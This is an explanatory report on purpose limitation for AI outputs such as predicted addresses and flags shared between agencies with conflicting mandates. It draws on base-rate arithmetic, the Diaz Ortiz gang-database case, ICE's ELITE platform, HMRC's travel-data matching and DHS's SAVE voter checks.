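# Purpose limitation for AI outputs shared between institutions with conflicting mandates

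## What purpose limitation means, and what changes when the thing shared is an AI output

Purpose limitation, a basic principle of data protection law, requires an institution to state in advance why it is gathering or making information, and to use that information only for the stated purpose or a compatible one. A new use is compatible if it is close enough to the original purpose for the law to allow it without new authority. A clinic that collects phone numbers to confirm appointments can probably use them to tell patients about new opening hours, but almost certainly cannot use them to help an insurer find customers.

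Purpose limitation matters most when information passes between institutions with different mandates. A mandate is the task that law or policy sets an institution, such as paying benefits or removing people from a country. The information may be an ordinary record, such as an address someone wrote on a form, or an AI output, which is whatever a model produces about a person, place or event. Lawmakers wrote purpose limitation with records in mind, and most experience with it comes from records, so how well it works for AI outputs depends largely on how similar they are to records.

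### Where the rule comes from

In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, chaired by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, proposed a code of practice for computer files on people. One of the five principles in its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, was that a person must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without consent. The committee also proposed that an organisation send no personal data to another system until it had both specified the limits on access and satisfied itself that the conditions of the transfer gave "substantial assurance" that the recipient would observe those limits.

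The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a looser version in 1980 and kept it when it revised its guidelines (OECD, 2013). Under paragraph 9, the holder must specify the purposes no later than the moment of collection, and later uses must be "not incompatible" with them. Paragraph 10 allows other uses with the person's consent or by "the authority of law", whereas the American principle had allowed them only with consent. According to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), the Council of Europe had already passed resolutions on private data banks in 1973 and public ones in 1974. The 1974 resolution let an agency change the purpose if a law permitted it, a competent authority granted an exception, or the data bank's rules were amended.

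The Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, was interpreting a 1995 directive that put public and private bodies under the same duty and added that purposes must be explicit. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, keeps that duty. It requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way incompatible with those purposes, with an allowance for archives, research and statistics. The United Kingdom reworded its own copy in 2025, in *Data protection and privacy*, Part 5 of its Data (Use and Access) Act. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that EU governments had agreed a position on amending the GDPR that keeps its definition of personal data.

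The Working Party puts the statement of purpose first because, until the holder has fixed a purpose, nobody can judge whether the data are relevant, accurate enough or due for deletion. A vague purpose therefore weakens every other protection.

Some writers think purpose limitation is out of date. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) collects their arguments. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova held that big data reaches its potential only through repeated reuse, and Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded that the principle would have to be abandoned. Biega and Finck reply with computing evidence that, in personalised search, translation and image recognition, each addition of data improves results by less than the one before, so companies could manage with much less data than they collect. This is a good answer to the claim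 that systems need ever more data, but a weaker answer to the claim that they need to reuse it. Biega and Finck grant that reuse sometimes has benefits, as when speech recordings from voice-operated devices help to predict the speaker's health. Their stronger argument is that purpose limitation keeps some balance of power between people and the organisations that hold information about them.

### Contextual integrity and function creep

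The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has given the best-known account of why people mind when information is put to a new use. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argued that information must move in a way that suits the setting it came from. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a fuller account, which describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition attached to the flow, such as confidentiality or a warrant. Each setting has norms that fix acceptable values for all five. For example, a patient tells a doctor about symptoms in confidence. If the same words reach an employer, the flow breaks the norm, even though the patient disclosed them freely.

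Nissenbaum's hypothetical government case is about records. The Census Bureau hands raw data to the immigration service. She counts this as a violation on its face, then considers whether the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting justify it. The last test covers effects that a plain weighing of interests would miss. For example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. The same test can also go against the patient, and Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may have to report some conditions to public health officials over a patient's objection.

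Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, acknowledges that contextual integrity is a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. But none of its five parameters is the recipient's use of the information, which is central to purpose limitation. An election office might receive an address to post a ballot, and later use it to strike the voter off the roll. The sender, recipient, voter and address are the same in both cases. One can write the permitted use into the transmission principle, but the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to make use a separate parameter. She says she is increasingly persuaded because of company takeovers, in which a buyer obtains data that the seller could never have sent it directly.

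People call a gradual change of use function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, so nobody notices when the system becomes a different one, and people who look back can honestly disagree about whether it did. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published the example of an employer that has a system for controlling workers' access to a site and starts using it to track attendance or check face masks. In an older case, the Social Security number was drifting towards use as a general identifier for Americans, and the 1973 committee wanted Congress to stop the drift by statute.

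### The kinds of AI output

A score is a number expressing how likely something is, such as a 0.83 chance that a person has changed address. A match is a claim that two things concern the same person, such as a face on a camera and a photograph on a driving licence. A flag is a yes or no, usually set by comparing a score with a threshold that somebody chose. A summary is text that a model writes about a case file, a call or a set of documents. It mixes facts from those sources with the model's own wording and sometimes its own claims.

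The trained model is a borderline member of the list. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) compares published definitions, and several of them, including an international standard and California's Senate Bill 53, describe a model as something that generates inferences or predictions from input, which makes the inferences the outputs and the model their source. But an institution can share the model too, and whoever receives it can produce new outputs about people the first institution never dealt with. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains why this has become a bigger worry. Developers used to need labelled data for each task, so recordings of seizures went into models about seizures, whatever the consent form allowed. General-purpose models have removed that accidental limit. Biega and Finck also found no practical way to remove someone's data from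 a trained model without considerable cost.

### An example: "probably moved"

In an invented example, a state health agency runs a public insurance programme and must periodically check that each enrolee still qualifies. It posts renewal letters, and people who do not answer can lose their cover. Some letters come back undelivered, so the agency builds a model that uses the returned mail and other agency records to flag some of the enrolees affected as "probably moved" and predict a new address for each. Staff send a second letter there. The agency is the producing institution, the body under whose rules the output was made, and its purpose is to get renewal letters to people who are entitled to them.

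The flag differs from an ordinary record in four ways.

Nobody supplied the AI output. The enrolee gave an address, and the model produced a different one. Nissenbaum pictures this as a food chain, in which analysts make higher-order data from lower-order data. In a famous case, analysts at the retailer Target worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. Companies commonly assume that the rules for the original data also govern what is inferred from it, so that a firm free to hold shopping records is free to hold a guess about pregnancy. Nissenbaum thinks this is backwards, and that the rules for pregnancy should, if anything, apply to the shopping records. The older principles give little direct help. A person can withhold an answer on a form but not a prediction that a model makes about them, and the OECD principles call for a purpose to be stated by the time of collection,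 though a prediction is arguably never collected. The 2025 British text now covers data collected "from the data subject or otherwise", which may or may not include data the holder generated itself.

The agency measured the output's errors for one use, but European law judges accuracy relative to purpose. Under Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, holders must correct or erase data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes" of the processing, and the Working Party concluded that a holder with a new purpose must satisfy the accuracy requirement again. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, uses the term "improper usage" for the same mistake with models, where someone reuses a model without understanding its original data and goals, and it behaves unexpectedly.

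Suppose the model catches 80% of people who have moved and wrongly flags 10% of people who have not. The agency runs it on 10,000 enrolees whose mail came back, half of whom have moved. The model flags 4,000 movers and 500 others, so 89% of its flags are right. An election office then borrows the model and runs it on 10,000 registered voters, of whom 5% have moved. It flags 400 movers and 950 others, so only 30% of its flags are right. The model is the same, but its flags are less reliable because moving is rarer among the voters. Sharing the finished flags instead of the model avoids this problem, but "moved" may still mean different things to the two offices. A student who spends the summer with a parent gets mail at a new address and may still be a lawful voter at the old one.

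The caveat also tends to get lost when a prediction is shared. "Probably" is part of what the flag means, but the receiving institution's database may well have a field for the address and none for the uncertainty. Once a clerk has copied the predicted address across and a colleague has read it out over the phone, people treat it as fact. Records have always had some of this trouble. The HEW committee wanted any dispute about a record noted and included whenever the holder disclosed the record again. That deals with doubts that arise when someone objects, but a prediction is uncertain from the start, and the person who could object may not know it exists.

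Last, it is often unclear which law covers the output. The OECD defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable individual, which includes a predicted address. American law mostly depends on who holds the information. The health privacy statute HIPAA binds particular "covered entities", and the Privacy Act of 1974 binds federal agencies, so a flag can lose one law's protection when it reaches the recipient without gaining equally strong protection from another. It can also be unclear what kind of data the output is. A predicted address on this list also reveals that the person is enrolled in public health insurance. A shared model is even harder to classify, since it may contain no entry for anyone.

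### Three requests for the flag

Three receiving institutions, which would use the output for their own goals, now ask for the list. The election office has a mandate to keep the voter roll accurate, which includes removing people who have left the area. Its use of the list might be compatible with the health agency's interest in knowing where people live if the office only wanted to mail notices to new addresses. The purposes conflict because mistakes have different consequences. A wrong flag costs the health agency a stamp, so it makes sense for the agency to set a low threshold for flagging people. If the election office removes voters based on the same flags, a wrong one can stop someone from voting.

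The immigration agency wants to find people and, in some cases, remove them from the country. A correct flag damages the health agency's mandate as much as a wrong one, and a better model makes the conflict worse. The health agency depends on people giving it their real addresses and opening its letters. Once enrolees believe that an address given for health cover may lead immigration officers to their home, some will stop giving it, including citizens and lawful residents who live with a relative at risk. Nissenbaum makes the same point about frightened patients.

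The tenant-screening firm has no public mandate. It sells landlords reports on rental applicants, and a landlord could mistake returned mail followed by a new address for a history of leaving without notice. Biega and Finck list unfair denial of opportunities among the harms of wrong inferences, and being refused a flat for this reason would be an example. Because the firm passes information on to its customers, the agency would be releasing the flag to every landlord who pays.

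The two exceptions in the OECD guidelines, consent and authority of law, suit these requesters rather well. The election office and the immigration agency can each look for a statute that authorizes its request. The firm can put a consent clause in the rental application, and most applicants will sign it because they need somewhere to live.

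## Tracing where an output can go: fusion centres and shared platforms

The health agency knows which three institutions have asked for its "probably moved" list. Others could get the list without asking, and the agency can find most of them by making a flow map before it releases anything. A flow map is a table with one row for each recipient, recording what the recipient gets, under which rule, why it wants the output, and whom it can pass the output to.

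Staff begin with the recipients they know about, then give every name in the last column its own row. They stop when no new names appear or when they reach a recipient that sells to anyone, since further rows would then add little. The last column should list everyone a recipient could share with, even if it has promised not to. An agency needs a row if its officers can search the producing institution's database, even if nobody sends it files. So does an agency that gets answers as a favour, as when one police force runs licence plate searches for another. Where staff cannot find out whom a recipient shares with, they should write "unknown" and treat the route as open.

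For the flag, the map might look like this:

| Recipient | What it gets | Under which rule | What it wants | Whom it can pass it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing contractor | Names and predicted addresses | Contract with the health agency | Payment for each letter | Its subcontractors |
| Federal health department | Enrolment file, with the prediction in the address field | Reporting rules of the insurance programme | Proof that the state covers only people who qualify | Other federal agencies, including the immigration agency |
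| Election office | Names and flags | State election law, if it authorises the request | An accurate voter roll | Anyone entitled to a copy of the roll |
| Fusion centre | Answers to an analyst's questions | Police request; federal rules on criminal intelligence for anything it stores as such | Leads on suspects | Every agency with access to its database |
| Immigration agency | Addresses | Data-sharing agreement | People to find and remove | Its software contractor; the border agency |
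| Tenant-screening firm | A flag on an applicant | Consent clause in the rental form | A report it can sell | Any landlord who pays |

The immigration agency has its own row, but it also appears in the last column of the federal health department's row, and it may well have access to the fusion centre's database. Even if the health agency refuses its request, the immigration agency can still get the addresses by either route, and the health agency might never find out. The federal department also receives only an entry in an address field, without the flag's "probably".

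### Fusion centres and 28 CFR Part 23

A fusion centre is a US state or regional office where local, state and federal agencies pool and analyse information. States and cities set up most of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and there are now about 80. State or city police usually run the centre, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and often the FBI post staff there. Federal officers at the centre can therefore ask about a local analysis, and federal officers elsewhere may be able to search the database that holds it.

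People dispute whether the centres are worth this exposure. In 2012 a US Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft reports that federal officers at fusion centres had written over 13 months. DHS had declined to publish nearly a third of them, and the subcommittee found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. DHS called the findings out of date, and a year later staff of the House homeland security committee concluded that the network was valuable but still needed work. The Senate inquiry is more damaging because it examined the reports themselves, but it covered only reports sent to Washington, so it left out any help the centres gave local detectives. Neither inquiry was designed to measure how often a centre's analysis was wrong about a person.

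The main federal limit on what a centre may store about people is Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It dates from 1980, and its *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (1993) were still in force in June 2026. Part 23 applies to criminal intelligence systems that several agencies share and that receive federal money under a 1968 crime control act. Under its *Operating principles* (2010), a system may keep intelligence on an individual only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. Reasonable suspicion, the standard US police must meet to stop someone, requires more than a hunch but less evidence than an arrest does.

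Once an entry is in the system, the operator must establish that each recipient has a need to know and a right to know the information for a law enforcement task, according to the *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993) from NCIRC, a federal centre that supports intelligence sharing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the operator must review each entry within five years and delete it if it no longer meets the entry test. Whoever decides to keep an entry must record their name, the date and the reason. Systems funded under the act also need federal approval before they give participants direct remote access.

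Part 23 leaves several decisions to the agencies it governs. The IT Law Wiki notes that it does not explicitly define "need to know" or "right to know". Each agency writes its own policy on who gets access, according to the guidance sheet *Complying With Requirements of 28 Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) Part 23* (2018). NCIRC's *System Data Fields to Assist in Complying With 28 CFR Part 23* says the operator may delegate the check for reasonable suspicion to the agency that submits the entry. It also recommends a compulsory field for the level of confidence in each entry, which for an AI output would be a place to record a qualifier such as "probably".

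The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Criminal Intelligence Sharing Systems; Policy Clarification* (1999) makes an exception for people who raise no suspicion themselves. An operator may enter them if this serves only to identify a suspect or if they are relevant to the suspect's criminal activity. A centre could not store "probably moved" as intelligence about an ordinary enrolee, because moving house is not a sign of crime. But if a suspect seems to be living with that enrolee, the centre could probably include the predicted address in the suspect's entry.

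### How Boston's gang points reached an immigration court

Cristian Diaz Ortiz came to the United States from El Salvador in 2015, aged sixteen, and lived with relatives in East Boston. He later applied for asylum, testifying that MS-13, a violent gang, had beaten and threatened him because he was an evangelical Christian. The government responded with evidence that he belonged to MS-13. In *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland* (2022), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced that evidence to its origins.

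Boston police officers write field reports after watching, stopping or talking to someone, and need no suspicion of a crime to do so. Reports on supposed gang members went to the Boston Regional Intelligence Center (BRIC), a fusion centre inside the police department. BRIC kept a Gang Assessment Database and gave people points. Each contact with a known gang member or associate counted for two points, and a gang tattoo for eight. People with six points were classified as gang associates, and those with ten as members.

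Diaz Ortiz had 21 points, all of them for being near other people:

| Date | What officers recorded | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | Smoking marijuana in an alley with another teenager | 2 | 2 |
| 13 September 2017 | Smoking marijuana on some steps with a "known" member | 2 | 4 |
| 28 November 2017 | A masked student, whom officers took for a member, joined his group at school | 5 | 9 |
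| 3 April 2018 | Skipping school and smoking marijuana in a park with a teenager who had a baseball bat | 2 | 11 |
| 28 May 2018 | "Loitering" with three teenagers | 2 | 13 |
| 1 June 2018 | Two encounters with groups of teenagers | 4 | 17 |
| 21 June 2018 | Sitting in a stadium after hours with four teenagers | 2 | 19 |
| 1 August 2018 | Leaving a park with two teenagers, with a bicycle chain and padlock in his backpack | 2 | 21 |

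DHS could use the database. On 20 August 2018 federal agents arrested Diaz Ortiz in an operation against MS-13, although he had no criminal record. A DHS agent then wrote a memorandum describing him as a "VERIFIED and ACTIVE" member, and attached the police reports and BRIC's verification. The agent also noted that MS-13 members often carry chains with locks as weapons, so the padlock became evidence against him.

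At the hearing that December, Diaz Ortiz testified that a Christian could not belong to MS-13. The immigration judge reasoned that he was probably not a real Christian, since according to the file he probably was a member. The judge therefore did not believe his account of persecution. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews such decisions, agreed. The government deported him in July 2019. A three-judge panel of the First Circuit upheld the decision in 2020, with one judge dissenting. The full court then reheard the case (en banc) and in January 2022 voted four to three to send it back for new proceedings.

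The majority's main objection was that nothing in the record explained why a contact deserved two points, or why ten were enough to establish that someone belonged to a gang. The list of things that earned points was also extremely broad, and included one point for any information that the other criteria did not cover. BRIC had applied the list erratically as well, giving the school encounter five points although it looked no different from those that earned two. Even if the school encounter had earned two points, Diaz Ortiz would still have reached ten on 28 May, about eight weeks later than he did.

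Circular evidence was a worse problem. Several reports identified Diaz Ortiz's companions as gang members because they were listed that way in the database, presumably under the same points system. Five meetings with one labelled friend made ten points, which was enough to label someone, and the friend's own label could have come from five meetings with someone else. The court also held that the reports should never have been in the database, because Part 23 requires reasonable suspicion of the individual and associating with suspects is not enough. That rule had been in force throughout but had not kept the entries out. Diaz Ortiz could hardly have objected in time, because the department did not normally notify people that they were in the database.

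Judge Lynch, dissenting with Chief Judge Howard, thought the majority had focused on the wrong issue, because neither the immigration judge nor the Board had mentioned the points. Both could rely on Diaz Ortiz's companions, the chain and his inconsistent answers about whether he rode a bicycle, and courts must accept such findings unless any reasonable judge would have to reject them. She also warned that the ruling would hinder a common police tool. Her strongest argument is for deference, since the immigration judge, unlike the appeals court, saw Diaz Ortiz testify. But the failure to mention the points is also part of the problem. By the time the score reached the courtroom, it had been reduced to the word "verified", and a judge who read only the memorandum would not have known that the word depended on a threshold.

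The majority did not bar immigration judges from considering police reports or hold that a breach of Part 23 makes evidence inadmissible. Boston had already changed its rule in June 2021. Field reports alone can no longer verify anyone, and a BRIC analyst and a supervisor must check each submission.

The Boston system was a points table written by people, not learned from data. A learned model would at least have needed examples, and its developers could have measured its errors on cases they held back. That would not have helped much if the examples were BRIC's own "verified" members, because the model would have learned to reproduce the points.

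### Shared platforms: ICE's ELITE

In Boston, an analysis moved from one institution to the next, and each stage left a document that the court could read. A shared platform instead draws on several institutions' records at once and produces outputs that none of them made. One example is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which the data analytics company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people.

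Much of what the public knows about ELITE comes from 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, published in January 2026, which drew on the tool's user guide, contract papers and the sworn testimony of an ICE officer known in court records as JB. The site then released a version of the guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Officers see a map of people they might detain, which they can filter by criteria such as location or criminal history. They can select people one at a time or by drawing a shape around an area. Selecting a person opens a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number, address, the source of the address and an "address confidence score" out of 100.

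The guide lists three sources of addresses: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the agency that handles citizenship and visa applications, and "CLEAR", probably the Thomson Reuters data broker product of that name. It gives 98.95 and 77.25 as sample scores. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is, so it rates how good the data look and may not match how often people actually live at the address. To find out, ICE would have to check, for example, how many people actually lived at the addresses that scored about 77. JB, however, described the score as the likelihood that someone lives at an address, and also testified that "there's no such thing as 100 percent".

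The health agency's predicted address could do well on such a confidence score because it would come from a government source and carry a recent date. Neither the source nor the date reflects the error rate of the model that predicted the address. If the platform treated the prediction like any other HHS address, the dossier might show a guess with a high score.

JB testified that officers use the map to find places where many potential targets live, and would pass over a single house where the likelihood was around 10 percent. The testimony came in a case about arrests in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025, when officers stopped a van and pulled out a 45-year-old woman. JB suggested that ELITE had helped generate leads for the raid, but the officers also ran licence plates and used a face recognition app. The evidence that ELITE led them to this woman is therefore thin, though the evidence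 about how they chose where to go is stronger.

According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, the judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they expected to find farm workers. He noted testimony that ELITE leads were generally not accurate, and that the map showed people with an "immigration nexus". This could include naturalised citizens who had once dealt with an immigration agency, so a lead could be bad even if the address was correct. The guide does tell officers to confirm that a person is removable before acting. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* reports that on 4 February 2026 the court granted a preliminary injunction against warrantless arrests made without an individual assessment of flight risk. The injunction does not stop ICE from using the software.

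Some claims about ELITE go beyond the guide and the testimony. The best known is that it uses data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The EFF, a digital rights group, inferred this because HHS data include Medicaid data, and *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) stated it as fact. The guide mentions HHS but not Medicaid, and HHS also holds other addresses, including those of people who take in unaccompanied migrant children. The claim is still plausible, because a 2025 agreement with the agency that runs Medicaid gave ICE access to personal data on nearly 80 million patients (Bove, 2026).

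The fullest official answer is the entry for *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE) in DHS's AI inventory. It describes the AI as commercial language models that extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. DHS says that officers review the results, and that the results are not a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. FedScoop reported that DHS therefore classed ELITE as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", which exempts it from the risk management that federal policy requires for high-impact AI. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) argues that this description conflicts with the reported use. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that the inventory significantly understates what the product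 does.

The two accounts may be easier to reconcile than the critics suggest. If the language models only extract addresses, and ordinary software draws the map and computes the score, the entry could describe the AI accurately but cover little of the tool. A person on the map faces the same risk either way, so a flow map should include whatever the officer sees, even the parts DHS does not count as AI.

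Palantir, DHS, HHS and Thomson Reuters did not answer 404 Media's questions. An internal Palantir document the site obtained earlier described the company's work for ICE as "intended to promote government efficiency, transparency, and accountability". The blog post *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes a Palantir warning that the software is not for mass prioritisation of locations. If the quotation is right, the officers in Oregon used the tool in the way the company had warned against.

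The last column of the map also has many entries. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that every ICE deportation officer's phone comes with ELITE, according to five ICE officials, and that new officers could open it before their background checks were complete. DHS and Palantir did not respond to Loftus either. According to the DHS inventory, officers share the leads they judge actionable with other ICE offices. Records also leave ICE. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports on court documents from Maine showing that ICE's data on people can feed screening by the border agency.

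ICE gave Palantir voter data, and the company was preparing to add them to a surveillance tool it had built for ICE, according to internal government documents described in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026). Those were ordinary records, but a prediction could take the same route. If the election office copied the health agency's predicted addresses onto its roll, they could reach the immigration agency as voter data, even if the health agency had refused to share them.

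## Deciding whether an output should be passed on

Once the health agency knows where its "probably moved" list could end up, it has to decide whether to release it. Officials who favour sharing usually cite cases where people died, or the government lost money, because one office lacked information that another had.

### The case for sharing

In early 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda operative, held a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put the two men on a watchlist until August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for them when they helped to hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that agencies treated information as their own property and released it only to people who could show a need for it. It wanted them to accept a duty to share. Its reasoning is hard to dismiss, because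 someone who holds one piece of information often cannot tell that it matters, and the person who holds a related piece does not know enough to ask for it.

Reviews of child deaths in England make the same argument about smaller facts. Victoria Climbié, aged eight, died in London in 2000 after abuse by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner. Social workers, police officers and doctors had all come across her, and Lord Laming's inquiry counted at least twelve chances to intervene. In 2022 a national panel that reviewed the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson again criticised the way agencies shared information. A bruise, a missed appointment or a change of address may mean much more to someone who can see all three than to the office that records one of them. But Laming also found that staff had failed to act on what they already knew, so more sharing might not have saved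 Victoria.

Sharing an output can save public money. US federal agencies estimated that they made $162 billion of improper payments in the 2024 financial year. Some of that was underpayment or missing paperwork, but much of it went to people who did not qualify. In the UK, the tax authority, HMRC, estimated that it overpaid £270 million of child benefit in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Parents must tell HMRC if they move abroad, but it might not contact them between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Sharing can also spare honest people trouble. HMRC argued that checking a few claimants against another department's data was less of a burden than regularly asking all 6.9 million families to prove their eligibility.

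President Trump took these arguments furthest in a March 2025 executive order on "information silos". He told agency heads, as far as the law allows, to give officials he designated access to all unclassified records and to seek "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including the health agency's insurance programme. The order treats a barrier between agencies as waste unless a law requires it, which leaves out the possibility that a barrier helps an agency do its job.

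Nearly all of this evidence concerns records, and the best of it concerns particular people whom someone already had good reason to worry about. It gives much weaker support for sharing a whole list of predictions, because a prediction can be wrong even if every record behind it is right, and it can be good enough for one office but useless to another.

### How a good flag becomes a bad one

Suppose the health agency improves its model, so that it now flags 90% of the people who have moved and 2% of those who have not. The agency runs it on 100,000 enrolees, of whom 10% have moved. The model flags 9,000 movers and 1,800 others, so 83% of the flags are right.

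The election office then wants to run the model on 100,000 voters every month to catch people who have moved since the last check. In a typical month, 0.5% of them have moved. The model flags 450 movers and 1,990 people who haven't moved, so only 18% of the flags are right. As in the earlier example, the model is the same but movers are rarer.

| Share of the 100,000 who have moved | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
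|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |

The number of right flags for each wrong one can be worked out in two steps. The first is to divide the share of movers the model flags by the share of other people it flags, which here is 90 ÷ 2 = 45. The second is to multiply the result by the odds that a person picked at random has moved. If 10% of people have moved, the odds are 1 to 9, so the model makes five right flags for each wrong one. If 0.5% have moved, the odds are 1 to 199, so it makes more than four wrong flags for each right one. For 83% of flags to be right again, the election office would need a model that wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand people who have not moved.

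Even this favors the election office, because it assumes that the 90% and 2% figures still hold for voters, although the agency built its model on returned mail, which the office may not have.

An office that takes the finished flags can run into the same problem by using only some of them. If it picks out the flagged people who voted in person last month near their old address, most of them may not have moved, even though 83% of the flags on the whole list are right.

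In three well-documented cases, institutions used another body's data to flag very many people. Officials or software matched or averaged records according to fixed rules, and none of the three cases seems to have involved AI. But the same arithmetic applies to flags from rules and flags from models, and the people flagged had the same trouble proving the flags wrong as people flagged by a model would.

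### Child benefit and airline bookings

In 2024 HMRC gave the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen child benefit claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not show conclusively where anyone lived. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the data include people who never boarded.

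In this pilot, experienced HMRC staff first checked payroll records for signs that the person still had a job in the UK, and dropped 13% of the matches they investigated. In the end, 54% of the matches were ineligible claimants.

HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. It could not get the experienced staff it had planned on and decided the payroll check was too complicated for temporary staff, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It also sent a form with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to other European countries, probably most of those involved. The Home Office's search had widened from the last 12 months to the last five years, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The flag had meant that someone might have left recently, but it now also covered people who had been away years earlier.

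HMRC stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants as soon as it opened their cases. By April 2026 it had found 38% of them ineligible. Another 59% had proved they were eligible or been cleared by payroll records. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Irish Republic looked as if they had never returned. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never took their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

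The fall from 54% to 38% may overstate how much worse the flags became. After the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and some of them may not have qualified. Still, removing the payroll check clearly stopped payments to thousands of people whom HMRC could have cleared from its own files. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided whether to suspend each payment, but this did not help much when the staff had little information besides the flag.

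The Home Office could not have foreseen this, because neither its agreement with HMRC nor the board that approved the sharing required HMRC to report changes in how it handled the matches. The accuracy of the flag therefore depended on a check that HMRC could drop without telling anyone.

The departments still had reason to share the data. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, although it had expected £128 million in the first year, and the auditors urged it to keep trying such methods. HMRC restarted in March 2026 with safeguards that were all available in 2025. It did the payroll check first, added ferry and rail data, opened only 50 cases a week and gave people a month to reply before stopping any money.

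### Voter rolls and citizenship records

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is a DHS system for checking whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. Election officials could hardly use it until 2025, because they needed a voter's immigration number and had to pay for searches one at a time. DHS then added Social Security data and let states upload their whole voter rolls. PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) reports that states had run at least 67 million registrations through it by September 2026.

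The new data was poorly suited to the new use because people born abroad often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security records may never show the change. Noncitizens are also very rare on the voter roll, as in the bottom row of the table above.

Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*, describes a study of the database, SAVE, by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and at least 22% of those flagged were citizens. At those rates, checking a million voters would wrongly flag only about 40 citizens, but they would make up more than a fifth of the 180 flags. The think tank concluded that SAVE is useful for confirming citizenship, but that officials should check any flag against other information before relying on it.

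An overall accuracy rate does not show this difference. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a supporter of SAVE, Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who thought 98% accuracy was pretty good for a government programme. If SAVE had wrongly flagged 2% of the 18 million voters in Texas, it would have flagged 360,000 people, but it flagged 2,724. It is unclear what the 98% measures, and a county clerk cannot use it to work out how likely a flagged voter is to be a citizen.

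Contreras (2026), in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*, reports that by September 2026 Texas had confirmed nearly 600 of its flagged voters as citizens, again about 22%, and had referred 117 people for investigation. The true number of citizens may be higher, because some people never answered the letters. Counts differ widely even for the 97 names in Travis County. The Associated Press put the share of citizens at between 10% and 21%, while the Washington Times reported a county filing that said 65 had already been verified as citizens.

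The harm came mostly from what states did with the flags. The Texas Tribune (2026), in an investigation with ProPublica, reported that Missouri told clerks to bar flagged voters temporarily before anyone had checked the flags. St. Louis County's list later shrank from 691 names to 133. Texas counties asked flagged voters by letter for proof of citizenship, and many counties cancelled the registrations of people who did not reply. The state's driving licence agency already held such proof for some of them, but the secretary of state's office did not ask for a check until May 2026, about six months after it had announced the results. After the check, the office told counties to reinstate the voters it had cleared.

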